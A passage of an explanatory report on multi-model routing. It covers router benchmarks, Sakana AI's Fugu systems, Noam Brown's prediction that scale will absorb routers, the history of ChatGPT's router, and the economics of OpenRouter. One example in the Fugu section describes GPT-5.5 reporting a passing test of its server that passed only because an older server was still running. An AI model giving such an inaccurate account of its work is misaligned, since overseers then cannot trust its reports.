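| GPQA | 80.3 | 19.3 | 55% | −13.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 90.3 | 9.1 | 76% | −14.7% |
| IFEval | 95.1 | under 5 | 88% | −32.4% |

A negative figure means the router did worse than the best single model. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the best model was nearly perfect and 88% of models tied on a typical question. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, left somewhat more room to improve on the best model, but the router still did worse.

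The oracle's lead was almost the same on GPQA and Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the router gained only on Omni-MATH. One likely reason is that graders scored Omni-MATH on five levels rather than as right or wrong, which gives the router more to learn from. Exactly one model had the top score on 8.4% of Omni-MATH problems, compared with 1.1% of GPQA problems.

Even the gain on Omni-MATH is fragile. The gain of about 1.4 points was no longer statistically significant after Lu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09). It also depended on which models were available, since the benchmark's classification changed when they removed all of OpenAI's models. Routing with larger embeddings, clustering or other refinements did not consistently beat the best single model.

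They also tried choosing eight models for their differing strengths instead of taking the eight with the highest average scores. The router then came closer to the best performance possible with its pool, but it scored eight points lower on Omni-MATH because the models' differing strengths didn't make up for the pool being weaker overall.

### The best case for many models: Sakana AI's Fugu

The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from Sakana AI, a Japanese company that sells access to a multi-model system (a compound system that uses two or more different models). Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions, both drawing on a pool that includes Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The basic version, Fugu, is a router that picks one model for each input, so it can choose a different model at each turn of a long task. Its developers ran every model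 in the pool several times on each training question and taught a small language model to predict which would do best.

Fugu-Ultra plans tasks as well as routing them. A language model writes a plan of up to five steps, specifying for each step the instructions, the model that should carry them out, and which earlier results that model may see. The planner was trained by reinforcement learning and received the full reward only when the final answer was correct. On one task, it had GPT-5.5 build a package server and then had Opus check for faults. Opus found that GPT-5.5's test of the server had passed only because an older server was still running.

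Sakana AI compared both versions with the three models on 11 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 is the best single model, with a simple average of 70.5. Fugu averages 71.9 and Fugu-Ultra 74.4. Using the best of the three models on each benchmark would give 72.8, which is more than Fugu but less than Fugu-Ultra. Fugu therefore repeats the pattern from LLMRouterBench, with a small gain that a good fixed assignment would exceed. Fugu-Ultra beats all three models on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, it scored 73.7% against 69.2% for Opus.

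It is hard to tell how much of that comes from having several models. Fugu-Ultra makes several calls where the others make one, and Opus might also have caught the fault in the server if it had built the server and then reviewed its own work. Sakana AI didn't publish a test in which one model fills all the roles on the same budget. The Decoder pointed out that the launch announcement left open how much the extra coordination raises token use and cost. The rivals' scores came from their own developers where available, so the scaffolds (the code, prompts and tools around each model) may also have differed.

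Two smaller experiments did hold the surrounding set-up constant. In one, each system spent about 14 hours improving the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra finished with an average error of 0.9774 and the best single model with 0.9781, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In the other, each system wrote a program to recover the reading order of 25 Japanese letters written in scattered script. Fugu-Ultra scored 0.776 and the best single model 0.642, a much clearer lead, but the task was small and unusual.

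A stronger model can also outperform a whole combination of models. Anthropic's Fable 5, which was not in Fugu's pool, scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. In September, Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reported that an updated system had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks. One of those five is Sakana AI's own. The updated system's pool also excluded Fable 5, its successor Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, the system scored 48.3 against Fable 5's 29.5. If these results hold up, they are the best evidence so far that a combination can outperform a stronger model it doesn't contain, at least on some kinds of work.

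### Long agent tasks

A router for single questions makes one decision, and it is soon clear whether that decision was right, but an agent may work through dozens of turns after the first prompt. 潘 reports that Shriyash Upadhyay, founder of the router company Martian, told The Information that even sophisticated routers struggle to predict the best model from a user's opening prompt. SWE-Router therefore observes a weak model's work for a few turns before choosing. Fugu chooses again at every turn. On one task it used GPT-5.5 to start merging two versions of a program, then switched to Opus when the merge produced a conflict.

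Training such a router is also harder. For a single question, developers can run every model and see which is right, but the value of a choice made halfway through a task depends on everything that follows. Sakana AI therefore judged whole tasks as successes or failures. It repeatedly tried many slightly different versions of the router and combined the most successful ones, a process loosely modelled on evolution.

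Switching models also forfeits the 90% discount on recently processed text. At $5 per million tokens, processing a 100,000-token history costs 5 cents if the next turn stays with the same model and 50 cents if it switches. A router that alternates between two models can lose much of what it saves on easy turns.

The system must also decide how much of the earlier models' work to show a new model. Sakana AI found that if every model reads all of its predecessors' work, the first one sets the direction and the rest follow, which defeats the purpose of bringing in a different model. It calls this "orchestration collapse". If the models see none of that work, they waste effort reopening the same files and rerunning the same commands. Fugu-Ultra keeps the models' work separate within a plan, except for results it selects to pass on, and shares the full record with later plans.

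Fugu's worst result suggests that these problems matter. It scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, ten points below Opus, which it could have chosen at every turn. Different scaffolds may explain part of the gap. But a router that scores this far below a model in its own pool loses more tasks than it gains by not always using that model. Cutting costs may be easier than improving results. According to 潘, the coding company Cognition says its router matched Fable 5 on a coding benchmark at 35% lower cost, partly by giving simpler jobs to a "sidekick" agent.

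### When benchmark scores mislead a router

Routers usually learn from benchmarks, because benchmarks have thousands of questions with known answers. Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable.

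A router trained on the index would rate these two models equally and send the work to the cheaper one, which is probably Astra, since Kan and colleagues describe Fable 5.2 as expensive. The company would then lose the 17 points, and the router's own figures would not show the loss. Even a router that split the work evenly would lose about half of those points. The tasks come from a single organisation, so the gap may be a different size for other work, but the reasons for it are general. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

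A company can avoid the problem by grading a sample of its own work and training the router on that. This is slow when people do the grading, and the grades soon go out of date. In October, the previous versions of the two models both scored 65% on Epoch's tasks, so a router trained on those grades would have been out of date within a month. Sakana AI says it continually retrains its coordinating models as new frontier models appear, an expense a company using one model doesn't have.

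## Are businesses moving to many models, or are stronger models absorbing the system?

Retraining a router for every new model makes sense only if routers stay useful. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the company's first reasoning models, doubts that they will. In a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he predicted that many of the things people were building around models, including scaffolds and routers, would "eventually be washed away by scale".

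### Brown's argument

Brown argued mainly from precedent. Before reasoning models existed, developers tried to get long chains of reasoning from ordinary models such as GPT-4o by building scaffolds, agent systems that called the model many times. After OpenAI trained models to reason on their own, developers could give them the question directly, and in Brown's view the old scaffolds often made the results worse. He expected the scaffolds since built around reasoning models to become unnecessary too.

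Brown held the same view about testing. Other people who began using a Pokémon game as a benchmark gave the models elaborate scaffolds, also called harnesses, to help them play. Brown wanted to test o3, then OpenAI's reasoning model, without one. He accepted that it would not get very far, and thought the right response was to improve the model until it did well at everything, including Pokémon.

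OpenAI wanted to move to a single unified model, which would not need a router. Brown conceded that routers were useful in the meantime and that there might be lasting reasons to route between providers. He advised developers not to spend six months building something they might have to throw away six months later.

The reasoning models absorbed one kind of system component, the series of extra calls that made a single model reason for longer. Other components give the model something it can't produce by reasoning. Brown's example was a person's date of birth. Without web access, a model that didn't learn the date in training can only make an educated guess, even after hours of reasoning. Reasoning can't produce a company's current data either, and access control also has to stay outside the model.

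Brown's ideal of "no harness" still allows a model to use tools. He was happy to let a model playing a board game call a tool that checks whether a move is legal. A model with tools and a search engine is still a compound system under Zaharia and colleagues' definition. Brown expects mainly the hand-written procedure that steers the model through a task to disappear.

Price differences between models will also remain once a unified model is available, though they may matter less. Suppose a large model costs $10 per million output tokens and a small one costs $1. If the large model writes 5,000 tokens on an easy question, the answer costs 5 cents. If it learns to stop after 500 tokens, the answer costs half a cent. The same 500 tokens from the small model would cost a twentieth of a cent, so switching to it would save less than half a cent per answer instead of nearly five cents. A company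 that answers a million such questions a day would still save $4,500 a day, but one that answers a few thousand would not recover the cost of building the router.

### Teams of agents on one model

Brown objected to earlier multi-agent work because it relied on hand-made rules, and he wanted methods that improve as computing power grows. He is not against systems in general. His team at OpenAI was working on agents that cooperate and compete, and he compared current AI systems to cavemen who had yet to build a civilisation.

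A year later, in the 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown gave scaffolds a larger role. He argued that longer chains of thought, scaffolds and multi-agent methods all improve performance as they use more computing at answer time. A single benchmark score doesn't show this, so he proposed plotting performance against the computing used. Such a plot would have shown how uneven it was to compare Gemini with 32 calls per question to GPT-4 with one.

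Mathematics provides some of the clearest evidence that scaffolds still help. In May 2026, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. Tandemly (2026) reports that the model scored 19% on its own and 48% within a system that tried several approaches in parallel, recorded failed proofs and reviewed every result before accepting it. Tandemly attributes the entire difference to that system. The system used more computing than a single attempt, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from its design and how much from the extra computing. In August, Google (2026) reported that teams of agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from its cheaper line, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science after working for hours or days.

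A harder result followed in December. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields, and a structure called the class group measures how badly. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that for any odd prime ℓ, the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields contain on average exactly 2 elements whose ℓth power is the identity, the group's equivalent of 1. Mathematicians had known this for ℓ = 3 since 1971, but for ℓ = 5 they could not even show that the average had an upper limit.

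凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that DeepMind's system proved the case ℓ = 5 in a 191-page paper. Two agent frameworks running on an internal version of Gemini 4, Cogentic and Aletheia2, produced the proof with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Cogentic also translated the main theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

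This was a full compound system, and all its agents ran on one company's model. It is strong evidence for building such systems but gives a buyer no reason to add a second provider. The arrangement is common in research mathematics, where Aarhus University describes the strongest current systems as typically agent scaffolds built on frontier models. So far in this field, developers have built more around models as the models have improved.

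### The router inside ChatGPT

ChatGPT became a test of Brown's prediction about routers when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It used a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router to choose between them. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data about when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. The company already planned to merge the system into one model "in the near future".

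OpenAI meant GPT-5's router to replace a menu of models that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that users disliked losing control over which model answered them, developers complained of worse performance, and some people suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. Windows Report's *OpenAI to Bring Back GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash* quoted Altman as admitting that the router "wasn't working as intended", which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. Part of the anger was unrelated to routing, since many users were attached to the older models that OpenAI had removed.

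OpenAI restored GPT-4o for some paying customers and, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported, let people choose between the models themselves. Altman still expected most users to want the automatic setting. Over the following year, OpenAI withdrew it from most of them:

- In December 2025, it ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for users on the free and cheapest paid plans. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* took the motive to be money.
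- In March 2026, it moved automatic switching for other subscribers into a settings menu, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).
- In August, it gave subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans one model for both quick and slow answers, with a slider to set how long the model thinks. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) gave consistency as a reason, because more thinking should not feel like a switch to a different model with its own tone.
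- In September, it retired automatic switching for those subscribers altogether, except for safety purposes, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record.

A router saves money only compared with sending every request to the strong model. OpenAI's free users could get by on the weak model, so until the December change, routing some of their requests to the strong one added to OpenAI's costs.

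OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) explain that the router's safety exception once sent sensitive moments, such as signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. In October 2025, OpenAI improved the fast model until it handled them equally well, then sent them there instead. A better model removed the original reason for routing, much as Brown predicted, but OpenAI kept the router.

Brown was right that one model would replace the pair behind the original router, but less right about who would choose how much it thinks. As of early December 2026, most users set the level of thinking themselves, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, although business customers can still have ChatGPT add thinking automatically. OpenAI also still runs several models, and much of the routing now depends on the subscription plan. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, Plus subscribers can use GPT-6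 Sol, and the highest setting on the Pro plans uses GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance for the best model move automatically to an older one.

Whether the model has absorbed the router depends partly on what counts as the model. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that OpenAI presented the router, safety mechanisms and reasoning options as part of GPT-5 itself.

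OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT is also weak evidence about routing among rival companies' models. OpenAI could merge its fast and slow models because it trained both, but it can't merge Claude with Gemini. The incentives also differ, because ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat fee. When the router picks a cheaper model, OpenAI keeps the saving and the user risks a worse answer. A company that pays by the token and runs its own router gets both the saving and the risk, and can judge whether the trade is worthwhile.

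Several people Goldman interviewed expected routing to last even within one company. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI platform Anyscale, said a developer can upgrade one part of a routed system without affecting the others or retraining a giant model. Aiden Chaoyang He, co-founder of TensorOpera, predicted that development would "spiral", with companies first routing between specialised models and then trying to consolidate them. ChatGPT's first year with a router fits that pattern fairly well.

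### What businesses bought in 2026

The largest bet on many models came from Stripe, a payments company. In August 2026, Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, whose gateway offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers. Alex Atallah, OpenRouter's chief executive, said in the announcement that no single model would be best for every task. Neither company disclosed the price, but press reports ranged from above $7 billion to above $8 billion (Riley, 2026, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal*).

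Three months earlier, investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion. Riley put its revenue in March at an annual rate of about $50 million, up from $19 million at the end of 2025, so $8 billion would be 160 times that. OpenRouter keeps about 5% of what customers spend on models through its platform, so if all its revenue came from that share, customers were spending about $1 billion a year. The price therefore reflects what Stripe expects the business to become and is poor evidence of how many companies already depend on routing.

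OpenRouter says it handles more than 10 trillion tokens a day. At that rate it would handle more than 3.65 quadrillion a year, over three times the traffic that Databricks reported for its own gateway. But OpenRouter's figure includes requests for which a developer chose the model in advance. It therefore measures demand for easy access to many models, and only part of that demand is for a program that picks among them.

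*Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) reported in August that open-weight models held the top five places in OpenRouter's usage ranking. OpenAI and Google each had one model in the top ten, and Anthropic had none.

The OpenRouter ranking understates the frontier companies' position because the platform's users are self-selected. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) attributed the platform's growth mainly to developers who try out different models while building agents. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, and that use doesn't appear in the ranking. The ranking also measures usage rather than revenue. If a frontier model costs ten times as much per token as an open one, it earns the same revenue from a tenth of the tokens.

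Companies that sell routing also report large savings for their customers. 潘 relays two figures for Evolve, a tool from the software company Palantir. McCarthy Building, a construction firm, said it used 60% fewer tokens in one quarter than a year earlier. Palantir reported one case where Evolve cut computing costs by 97%. Both are examples vendors chose to sell the product, and neither shows what the average customer saves.

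These figures are also weak evidence for using many providers. Moving a request to a cheaper model lowers the price of each token but doesn't by itself reduce the number of tokens. McCarthy's 60% probably came more from Evolve's other functions, which rewrite prompts and stop software from sending the same request twice. The 97% saving came from moving a task from GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Both are OpenAI models, so OpenAI kept the customer. Cognition's 35% saving is a benchmark result, so buyers can learn little from it about customers' bills.

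Some firms want several providers for reasons other than cost. Some want a backup in case one provider's service fails. Others worry about handing valuable data to a frontier company. Joseph Perla, founder of the routing company TrustedRouter, told Mills that customers were coming to him because "they don't like what Anthropic is becoming". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a better frontier model wouldn't remove this kind of distrust.

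### Who keeps the profit

Mills concluded that routing turns models into interchangeable commodities and could therefore threaten the frontier companies' profit margins. Ghodsi had been making a similar argument at Databricks. The best evidence for this view is that the frontier companies have lowered their prices. Mills reported that the average cost of a token had fallen sharply since a peak in mid-May because these companies were trying to win back customers. They would have had little reason to cut prices if their customers could not easily switch.

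Price cuts on frontier models also weaken the case for routing. Suppose a frontier model costs $10 per million tokens, a cheap one costs $1, and a router splits the tokens evenly between them. The average price is $5.50, which is $4.50 less than using the frontier model alone. If the frontier company then halves its price to $5, the average falls to $3, but the router saves only $2. The business using the router still has to pay to maintain and retrain it, and still runs the same risk of sending a hard request to the wrong model.

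Lower prices need not reduce the frontier companies' profits if customers use more. Matan Grinberg, chief executive of the routing company Factory AI, told Mills that demand for intelligence is high enough for several kinds of company to succeed, and that routing platforms bring the labs' models more users and more work. If a lab halves its price, it has to sell twice as many tokens to maintain its revenue, and more than that to maintain its profit, because each token costs money to produce. Grinberg's view is most plausible for difficult work, where a cheap model's failures can cost more than it saves on tokens, and least plausible for simple tasks such as summarising emails, for which many companies' models are already good enough.

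Routing companies face the same pressure. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* that routing could itself become a commodity. A basic router is easy to build. 潘 reports that Hunter Bown, who works on agents at Arcee AI, gives a cheap DeepSeek model a list of other models and asks it to choose one for each prompt. Meta is reportedly developing an OpenRouter competitor and may use it to lower its own AI costs.

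OpenRouter's position is even more awkward because its fee is a percentage of what customers spend. When a customer spends $100 on a frontier model, OpenRouter keeps about $5. If its router moves that work to a model that costs a tenth as much, it keeps about 50 cents and needs ten times the traffic to earn the same amount. Albergotti thinks Stripe's ownership can help by letting OpenRouter focus on its relationships with customers and worry less about its margin on each call.
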